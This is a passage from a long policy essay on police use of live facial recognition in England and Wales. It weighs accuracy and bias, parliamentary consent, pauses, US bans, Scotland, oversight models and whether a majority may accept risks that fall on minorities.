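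Police now scan far more people than in the early trials, but they do not appear to have started keeping facial templates of passers-by who are not on a watchlist. Liberty considers it good practice to delete unmatched faces immediately and wants the law to require it.

### Deployment before Parliament has agreed

1. Police should have Parliament's agreement before they use a power that affects the whole public.
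2. Forces in England and Wales have scanned crowds since 2016 without a law written for the purpose.
3. So they should stop until Parliament has passed one.

Politicians have called for a pause or ban for years. According to Big Brother Watch, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended an immediate moratorium in 2019. IET's *MPs call for urgent stop to police use of facial recognition tech* reports that in 2023 dozens of MPs and peers, including the former Brexit secretary David Davis and the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey, called for police to stop using the technology and said that wider use lacked a democratic mandate. Councils in Haringey, Newham, Islington and South Oxfordshire passed motions for a ban, but these were symbolic because councils don't direct the police.

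Computer Weekly reports that the government announced 40 more live facial recognition vans nearly three weeks before its consultation on the rules closed. Big Brother Watch called the expansion a fait accompli.

Court rulings and public support do not fully answer the argument. The police can reply that the courts have accepted their legal basis, but judges decide whether a use is lawful, not whether Parliament should have debated it first. The government can reply that the public is on its side, and its paper *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* reports signs of public support for police use with the necessary safeguards. But a national majority can support the cameras even if they mostly scan other people's streets.

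The weakness of this argument is that Parliament could meet it by passing a law that permits everything police do now. The other objections would remain.

### If the software made no mistakes

| Argument | With perfectly accurate software | Remedy it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors | Disappears | A pause for any product that fails a test |
| Unequal exposure | Remains, because police still choose the sites and the names | Limits on sites and watchlists |
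| Scanning everyone | Remains, and may grow stronger | A ban, or use only for rare and grave purposes |
| No agreement from Parliament | Remains until Parliament legislates | A pause until then |

Perfect accuracy may strengthen the argument against scanning everyone, because the software would be better at following people. But it would remove the objection that the public finds easiest to understand, so campaigners who rely mainly on bias in the software risk losing their case when the algorithms improve.

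### What campaigners and the government propose

| | Live use | Who could be on a watchlist | Check on the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy International | Prohibited | Nobody | A judge approves the other permitted uses of facial recognition |
| Big Brother Watch | Prohibited, or at least limited as in EU law | If limited, as in EU law | If limited, as in EU law |
| Liberty | Prohibited, with exceptions | Suspects in the most serious crimes, people who threaten life, some victims and missing people | An independent authority approves every use |
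| Joint statement | Prohibited, with exceptions | People who threaten life, adults facing long sentences, some victims and high-risk missing people | A judge or independent authority approves every deployment |
| Government | Permitted, with more vans | Wanted people who officers believe could be in the area | A new watchdog can ask a court to stop a force |

Eleven groups, including Liberty and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI and data research body, signed Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026) in June. Many of the signatories consider the risks unacceptable in many settings, but they describe their list of requirements for a new law as pragmatic and as the minimum it must contain.

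The statement is stricter than EU law about which offences qualify. The EU threshold is based on the maximum sentence for a crime, whereas the statement's is based on the sentence a court would probably impose, which must be at least four years. Many burglars would not meet that threshold, because the English guideline for burgling a home has a starting point of three years even in its most serious category. The offence must also be on a British statutory list of mainly violent, sexual, terrorist and burglary offences.

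That second condition matters for over-policed groups because the EU's list of offences, which Liberty broadly supports, includes drug trafficking, which police mostly discover by looking for it. Under EU rules, heavier past searches in one district could therefore still affect who is on a watchlist. The British list largely avoids this problem.

The government and the joint statement differ most on how sure police must be that wanted people will be in the area. The Home Office says police will use the cameras only where they believe wanted people "could be present". Almost anyone wanted in London could be in Croydon on a given day, so the Met might satisfy that test with its current list of about 17,000 names. The signatories would require reasonable grounds to believe that each listed person will be there, and proof that officers had tried less intrusive ways of finding them. That would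 probably reduce the list to a few dozen names or fewer.

A list that short would produce few arrests, which is why police leaders oppose such limits. Al Murray, who directs the government's new policing AI centre, says the technology helps officers find wanted people faster and spend more time on victims. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, concedes that live facial recognition "had a difficult start" but expects it to catch many more criminals, with an officer making the final decision. Both commented in the Home Office's announcement, and both support legal safeguards.

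Some proposals fall between these positions. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, would let police keep authorising ordinary deployments but require independent approval for those that need closer scrutiny. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* proposes pausing the expansion until auditors have thoroughly examined how police forces protect data. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, also warns against copying the EU's law, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to avoid.

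It can be hard to say when a pause should end. For example, the government could say that the data protection regulator's audits have met Statewatch's condition for ending one, and Statewatch could reasonably disagree because the regulator agreed them with the police forces.

Other campaigners want individual forces to give up the technology. In August 2026, eight groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to abandon its plan to introduce live facial recognition cameras (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

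William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the government's plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new watchdog will have enough money. In mid-November, he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

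### What a national pause would cost

At the Met's 2025 rate, a six-month pause would prevent or delay about 565 arrests in London. Some of the suspects would be dangerous, and officers would find an unknown share of them by other means.

A complete pause would prevent some of the research that could settle the dispute. Researchers can record the ethnicity of people on watchlists while the cameras are off, but they can't measure the cameras' effect on crime. A pause on everyday use, with exceptions for serious cases and a controlled trial, would let them do both. The argument for stopping all use before the research is done is that police forces otherwise have little reason to hurry. Essex Police, for example, had scanned the public for almost a year before it paused.

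### The pauses in South Wales and Essex

South Wales Police did not immediately resume live scanning after it lost the Bridges case in August 2020. National guidance followed in March 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that summer. By May 2023 the force was scanning crowds again, including at a Beyoncé concert in Cardiff.

That pause led to clearer rules and a proper test of accuracy, but not to an examination of who was on the watchlists, because the judges had not criticised the watchlists' effect on different groups. Forces tend to correct the faults a court or regulator has identified, so the conditions for ending a pause matter more than its length.

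Essex Police set its own conditions in private. The public did not learn of the August 2025 suspension until March 2026, when the data protection regulator mentioned it in an audit report. Biometric Update says the force stopped for that audit, but the audit took place in November, and the force has cited its false alerts and the Cambridge findings.

Big Brother Watch said it had warned Essex Police almost a year earlier about the force's failure to check the software's accuracy. During the pause, Essex raised the minimum image size, introduced quarterly reviews by ethnicity and updated the algorithm. It resumed in April 2026 with the same threshold. It had also arranged for Pete Fussey, an academic who studies police surveillance, to review its evaluation, but in February had not yet agreed a date for one part of his work.

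Essex Police says its new policy allows it to put its own officers on a separate watchlist and send them past the cameras during a deployment. Regular tests of this kind, with enough officers from different backgrounds, would show whether the system still recognises Black people more often. The results announced since April do not include this comparison.

Those results come from Corsight, which supplies the algorithm and reports no false matches. It counted 173 alerts but only 143 interventions by officers, and does not explain the other 30 alerts. The force's policy counts an alert as false if an operator rejects it on screen, even if nobody approaches the person. So either operators believed all 30 were correct and officers still did not intervene, or Corsight counted only mistakes that officers confirmed face to face. The figures are encouraging, but they should not come only from the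 company selling the product.

### The companies that stopped selling

In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, three large American companies withdrew from the police market. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until the country had a national law based on human rights.

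The moratoria had little effect on British policing, because forces bought their software from other companies, such as NEC and Cognitec. The promises were also narrower than they sounded. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric matching platform for the Home Office, with facial matching to be added later. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 statement, which had ruled out general-purpose products and uses such as mass surveillance.

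Microsoft's condition could have put pressure on Congress if the main police suppliers had adopted it too. Congress has not passed such a law. A company can also end its moratorium without asking anyone, so these promises are a poor substitute for legislation.

### American city bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, by a vote of eight to one. More than a dozen cities followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. San Francisco soon had to amend its ban because officials realised that it covered city-owned phones that staff unlocked with their faces.

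Some officers responded to the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. These are small numbers for large cities, so the bans probably did reduce use. The bans mostly affected searches of still images, because few American police departments scanned crowds live.

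Some governments eased their bans as violent crime rose. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's specific approval to use facial recognition, which amounted to a ban. A year later, it allowed listed uses with software that scored at least 98% in federal tests across demographic groups. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022.

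New Orleans also shows how a restriction can fail. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects, with trained examiners checking the results. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning passers-by and sending alerts to officers' phones for about two years. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police chief suspended them that April while the department checked whether they broke the rules. When a law lists permitted purposes, somebody outside the police needs to check the records, including those of private partners.

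No study appears to have compared crime in cities with bans to crime in similar cities without them. Such a study might find little difference, since many of the cities had hardly used the technology before they banned it. The repeals show that politicians feared the consequences of a ban, but they are not evidence that the bans caused any crime.

### Scotland

Police Scotland has never introduced live facial recognition. In February 2020 a committee of the Scottish Parliament found no justification for the force to invest in it, and the force put its plans on hold. Scotland then appointed a biometrics commissioner and, in November 2022, brought in a statutory code of practice for police use of biometric data. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that the Scottish government intends to make sure police use is lawful before any deployments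 start.

Scotland's approach of settling the law before police use live facial recognition addresses the argument about democratic agreement better than England's does. Ministers can refuse the cameras without taking away something officers already rely on, and no force has vans or contracts to protect. But settling the law first does not guarantee strict rules, and the delay covers only live scanning. Scottish police still run retrospective searches.

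Scotland may have missed some arrests by waiting to use live facial recognition, but nobody has estimated how many. Researchers could investigate this by comparing Scottish town centres, which don't have the cameras, with English ones such as Croydon's, as long as they allowed for differences in how the two countries record crime.

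## Who should decide whether a deployment is acceptable?

Police forces in England and Wales decide when and where to use live facial recognition without needing prior approval from anyone outside the force. The officers who decide know the most about a deployment, but their force's past decisions may be why it affects some groups more than others. Judges and regulators are more independent but know less. Elected bodies answer to a majority that may be little affected, and the people most affected seldom have the power to refuse.

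| Who decides | What they can stop | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| The police force | Any deployment, at once | The watchlist, the intelligence and past results |
| An elected local body | In some American cities, the purchase or use of a tool; in England, nothing directly | Local opinion and whatever the police report |
| A judge or independent authority | A single deployment before it starts, if the law requires approval | What the police put in the application |
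| A national regulator | Unlawful use, usually after it has begun | Records from several forces |
| The legislature | Whole categories of use | General evidence, but little about particular streets |
| The communities most affected | Very little, except through protest or a lawsuit | Who gets stopped and how officers treat them |

### The police and their ethics committees

A police force can act faster than anyone else. Essex Police switched off its cameras on the day of its third false alert in nine days. But it also decided when to switch them on again, and the public heard nothing for seven months. When police chiefs restored the lower threshold for national searches, they were responding to forces that wanted more leads, and the people the software wrongly returned as possible matches had no say.

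Senior managers and technical teams usually decide whether to deploy facial recognition, but not all police staff want it. Kearney and colleagues (2024), cited by Jorgensen and colleagues, interviewed 40 people working for Police Scotland and found that officers were averse to facial recognition and to software that predicts reoffending.

Several British forces consult ethics committees, which give advice but cannot veto a project. The West Midlands committee, set up in 2019, shows how useful one can be. It has outside members and publishes its minutes. It reviewed a Home Office-funded tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Wired reported in 2020 that the developers had found a coding error, and that the tool's accuracy fell from a claimed 75% to below 20% once they corrected it. The committee advised against continuing with the tool in that form, and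 police never used it operationally.

That committee had technical details of the tool before anyone relied on it. Committees without such access, or without the right members, are weaker. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), by Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, found that the ethics body overseeing South Wales Police's facial recognition trials had no independent human rights expert. The audit also found that the trials it examined lacked regular scrutiny from the marginalised communities they affected most.

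Good advice has little effect if a police force can judge for itself whether it has followed it. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, set five conditions for live facial recognition, including evidence that the cameras would not produce racial or gender bias in police operations. The Metropolitan Police decided in January 2020 that it was ready to begin regular use. A force could keep the final decision but be required to publish a written reply to each recommendation before deploying, which would at least show when it had overruled its advisers.

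### Elected councils and surveillance ordinances

More than 20 American cities and counties have ordinances that give elected councillors a say over police surveillance tools. Santa Clara County in California passed the first in 2016. Police who want a new tool must typically publish a policy for its use and a report on its likely effects, explain the tool at a public hearing and get the councillors' approval in a vote. They then report every year on how they used it.

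In Oakland, a commission of residents also reviews each proposal before the council votes. The commission grew out of a dispute over a planned surveillance centre that would have combined camera feeds from across the city. The council scaled back the plan in 2014 after protests. Unlike most councillors, commissioners have time to read a technical policy line by line. The council banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 with the commission's support.

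San Diego's experience shows why councils need help assessing surveillance technology. In 2016 its councillors approved new streetlights that the city presented mainly as a way to save energy. Thousands of them contained cameras, and police began using the footage in 2018, before most residents knew about it. The city later passed a surveillance ordinance and appointed a privacy board. In 2023 the board advised against a police plan for new streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, but the council approved it.

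Voters can also loosen the rules. In March 2024 San Franciscans passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. By then officers may rely on the tool, which would make it harder for the city's supervisors to reject the policy.

In New Orleans, police avoided the council's scrutiny by using cameras that the city did not own. Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer, ran the network that sent live alerts to officers' phones. The council required the police to report their use of facial recognition, but The Washington Post found in 2025 that those reports included none of the cases arising from the alerts. Officers also left the technology out of most of the arrest reports the newspaper obtained. An ordinance therefore has to cover information from cameras owned by others as well as equipment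 the police buy. San Francisco's ordinance does, but its officers still asked other agencies to run searches, so somebody must also be able to inspect the records.

English councils have much less power. The mayor of London and the police and crime commissioners elsewhere set budgets and priorities, but the law leaves operational decisions to chief officers. This protects policing from politicians who might want to use it against their opponents. It also means the London Assembly can question the Met's commissioner about the cameras in Croydon but cannot order their removal. The government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028 and pass their work to mayors and council leaders.

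### A judge or an independent authority

EU law requires approval from a court or an independent authority before a live search, except in emergencies. Liberty wants Britain to copy that rule, including the 24-hour limit for seeking approval when police start a search urgently without it. Statewatch also wants an outside body to approve or refuse every request, while Gikay would require this only for certain deployments.

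Independent approval looks workable, though police could object that it would be slow. Britain already has an independent office that decides most police requests for phone and internet records, and these far outnumber facial recognition deployments. If a reviewer spent half a day on each of the Met's 231 deployments in 2025, the reviews would take about 116 working days, roughly half of one person's working year. Approval would be harder for deployments that respond to intelligence received the same morning, so an emergency procedure is important.

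Reviewers may also approve nearly everything. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises secret intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of some 34,000 applications. Critics called it a rubber stamp because judges heard only from the government. But the number of refusals understates the court's influence. Its presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, the government substantially changed about 24% of its applications during the court's review.

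Unequal exposure to facial recognition builds up over many deployments, each of which may be defensible. A reviewer who sees only one application can judge the reasons for it, but cannot tell how many earlier applications covered the same area. A single authority for all forces could count deployments by area and stops by ethnicity, and ask the police to explain any unequal pattern before it approves another request. It could also appoint a lawyer to argue against an application.

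### Regulators

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority stopped the interior ministry from deploying Sari Real Time, a live facial recognition system for police use in public places. It ruled that the ministry had no adequate legal basis for the system and warned that using it would subject people to mass surveillance.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, has comparable powers but has not used them to stop a police deployment. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. It has relied on audits and recommendations with police forces. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supports responsible police use of facial recognition and argues that data protection law must remain central to the rules.

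A regulator can examine several forces at once, so it has a wider view than a judge. But it depends on the police to tell it about problems. The Information Commissioner's Office learned of the bias in the national search software more than a year after police chiefs did. A regulator's objections may also fail. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the High Court that the Met's policy was incompatible with human rights law, but the judges found for the Met.

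### The government's plan for a new law

A legislature can set limits that a police force cannot change. Scotland's parliament approved a code of practice before any police force there had used live facial recognition. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner would still support Police Scotland using the technology in future, primarily to protect women, girls and children from male violence.

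For England and Wales, the Home Office announced its plan on 4 November 2026, more than ten years after the first deployments. The plan has four main parts:

- a specific law requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence
- independent testing of the technology for bias by age, sex and race
- a single oversight body that can monitor forces and, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop them using the technology
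- a statutory code of practice for the police, with a separate code for businesses such as shops that use facial recognition against crime

The government's response to the consultation adds that the new body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers, and that the law will cover other public bodies as well as the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked for a wide scope, including councils and the tax and benefits departments.

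An injunction is a weaker check than prior approval. The oversight body would have to discover a breach, gather evidence and persuade a judge, and the force could keep scanning in the meantime. A van deployment lasts a few hours, so an injunction could only prevent later ones. Under prior approval, the police would have to make their case first, and the cameras would stay off until the oversight body approved the deployment.

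The oversight body would also be limited to enforcing the rules it is given. A force that sent its facial recognition vans to the same largely Black neighbourhood every week could satisfy the government's rule that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area. Testing the software for bias would not reveal the problem. The body could act only if the law or the code also required forces to measure and justify unequal effects.

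On 17 November William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, asked who would determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each technology. The government has not said whether ministers, the oversight body or the forces themselves would decide. Webster also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the Act and which it would leave to the code. Ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act, so a limit on watchlists would be more secure in the Act. At recent deployments Webster has seen differences in practice between forces, and national standards might reduce those differences.

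The government intends to put these measures in its Police Reform Bill. There was no sign of the bill in Parliament by early December, so the oversight body's exact powers are unknown. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), which MPs opened on 25 November, asks what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. The inquiry will accept evidence until 3 February 2027, but the government's vans are already in use.

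### What the public has agreed to

British police describe their work as "policing by consent", meaning that their authority rests on the approval of the public as a whole, not on each person's agreement to a particular stop or scan. The government cites public support for facial recognition, so it matters whom researchers asked and what they asked about.

The main evidence is a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Researchers drew a random sample from a large panel in January 2025 and invited extra people from ethnic minorities to compare groups. Of those surveyed, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. When asked about live cameras looking for suspects, 59% said their use was always or usually acceptable, 29% said it was sometimes acceptable and 8% said it never was.

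White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support police use, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say live scanning for suspects was never acceptable. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live cameras. Only 207 respondents were Black, so any percentage for them could be off by about eight points in either direction.

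Support varied widely with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Even in that last group, only 39% were opposed, and the rest had no firm view. The Home Office warns that differences between ethnic groups may have causes other than ethnicity, and trust is an obvious candidate.

The survey's answers about place are the most relevant to over-policing. In high-crime areas, 79% of respondents found live cameras always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in low-crime areas, and only 37% accepted them on residential streets. Many of those who approved of cameras in high-crime areas presumably live elsewhere. Respondents were most favourable when the crime was murder, terrorism or sexual violence, but theft is the most common reason for arrest at the Met's cameras.

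Only a quarter of the people surveyed had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition. The survey is good evidence that most people do not object to it in principle, but much weaker evidence that they accept the Met's list of 17,000 names, which nobody described to them.

The government's consultation cannot fill that gap. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of the public. Officials held a separate dialogue with under-represented groups, who are less likely to answer a consultation, and published a report on it. Such a dialogue can explore why people object, but it cannot show how many others agree.

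### What people say after discussing it

People who have time to question experts tend to attach conditions to their support. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public spent 60 hours in workshops and heard from police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. The council asked for stronger laws, minimum standards and an independent oversight body. The government is now proposing versions of all three.

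The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) found a similar view among 36 Londoners in June 2026. They were often frustrated with everyday policing but did not oppose the police in principle, and most supported greater use of technology, with conditions.

Jorgensen and colleagues' August 2026 study concentrated on racial bias. Its 30 participants were 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics, and about half came from ethnic minorities. The researchers divided them into six mixed groups, then remixed the groups after lunch so that confident speakers would not dominate the same people all day. Each group had a short information sheet about each use of AI and rated that use's risk as low, medium or unacceptable.

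Most groups accepted live facial recognition. The three that rated it all chose medium. Their conditions included using it only against "high-harm crime", never for minor offences such as cannabis use, and checking the watchlist for bias. They also wanted community consultation and openness about who was on the watchlist and where the cameras went.

The Met does not meet those conditions. Its policy lets officers put drug suspects on watchlists for hotspots, most of its camera arrests are not for the most serious crimes, and it does not publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. A police force that quoted the groups' acceptance without their conditions would misrepresent them. Jorgensen and colleagues warned that citing their work as evidence that communities had been consulted would be a misuse of it.

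Most of the study's participants came through the police programme on race, so they were willing to work with the police. The study acknowledges that people who refuse to cooperate with the police, perhaps because of how officers have treated them, were absent. One participant noted the lack of young people. One of the researchers also worked as a contractor for the Met, which the study declares as a possible conflict of interest.

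Even in balanced groups, several community representatives hesitated to speak at first because they lacked technical knowledge. Many police participants knew just as little about AI but needed less encouragement. Everyone seemed comfortable taking part by the end of the day, but this difference can make a deliberation favour the police unless its organisers allow for it.

### May a majority accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority?

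Black people make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales. If all of them opposed facial recognition, national support could still be 60%. A national majority is therefore almost no evidence that the people most likely to be stopped agree.

Supporters of letting the majority decide can point out that nearly every public policy burdens some people more than others. A new bypass, for example, helps a whole town but brings noise to the few houses beside it. If each group could veto any policy that burdened it unequally, governments could do very little. Somebody would also have to decide who speaks for each group. Black Londoners include shopkeepers who want thieves caught, parents of murdered teenagers and young men whom police have repeatedly searched, and they may disagree about a deployment.

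The law professors Dan Kahan and Tracey Meares offered a more careful version of this argument in *The Coming Crisis of Criminal Procedure* (1998). They held that courts should defer to a community that chooses tough policing, provided the people who choose it also bear its burdens. One of their examples was a 1992 Chicago ordinance that let police order suspected gang members and anyone with them to move on. Many residents of high-crime Black neighbourhoods supported it, and their sons and neighbours would be among those moved on.

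Albert Alschuler and Stephen Schulhofer replied in the same year that Black city council members were divided over the ordinance. They argued that its burdens fell on young people with little influence, even within their own neighbourhoods. Police issued more than 89,000 orders and made more than 42,000 arrests in three years. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999) because it was too vague.

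A national majority fails Kahan and Meares's own test because most of its members live in places that police seldom scan. A vote in Croydon would come closer to meeting it. But an older shopper there would only be scanned, while a young man under a court order might be stopped every few weeks, so the reply to Kahan and Meares would still apply.

Majority voting can also choose the worse of two policies. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people belong to group A and 10 to group B, and that we could score how much each policy helps or harms a typical member of each group.

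| Policy | Each member of A | Each member of B | Total for 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wanted is on the watchlist | +0.9 | −2.0 | +61 |
| Only serious suspects are on the watchlist | +0.75 | +0.3 | +70.5 |

Group A would vote for the longer list because its members gain slightly more from it, even though the shorter list has the higher total and leaves both groups better off than having no cameras. The voters in A can choose badly without being prejudiced, because they do not experience the harm to B. Nobody can measure gains and harms this neatly, but the example shows that a majority can approve a deployment without accounting for the harm to a minority.

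Anti-discrimination law exists partly because majorities make choices that discriminate against minorities, so a facial recognition deployment can be popular and still be unlawful. But someone has to challenge it in court, and they usually lack the figures needed to win.

The majority has a good claim to decide whether police may use live facial recognition to look for murderers and rapists, because minorities also suffer from those crimes, often more than the majority does. Its claim is weak when police want to put people on watchlists for minor offences that officers mostly discover by searching one group more than others, because the majority would bear little of the harm and the benefit may be small.

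Residents of heavily scanned areas could have more influence without a veto. For example, a petition signed by 500 people in a ward could oblige the independent authority to publish the ward's figures on stops, arrests and victims by ethnicity, and to hold a public hearing before it approved more deployments there. The police could still win approval by showing that the cameras protected the same residents they burdened. Well-organised opponents might use petitions just to cause delay, so the law would need to limit how often they could force a hearing, and to let urgent searches for dangerous suspects go ahead.
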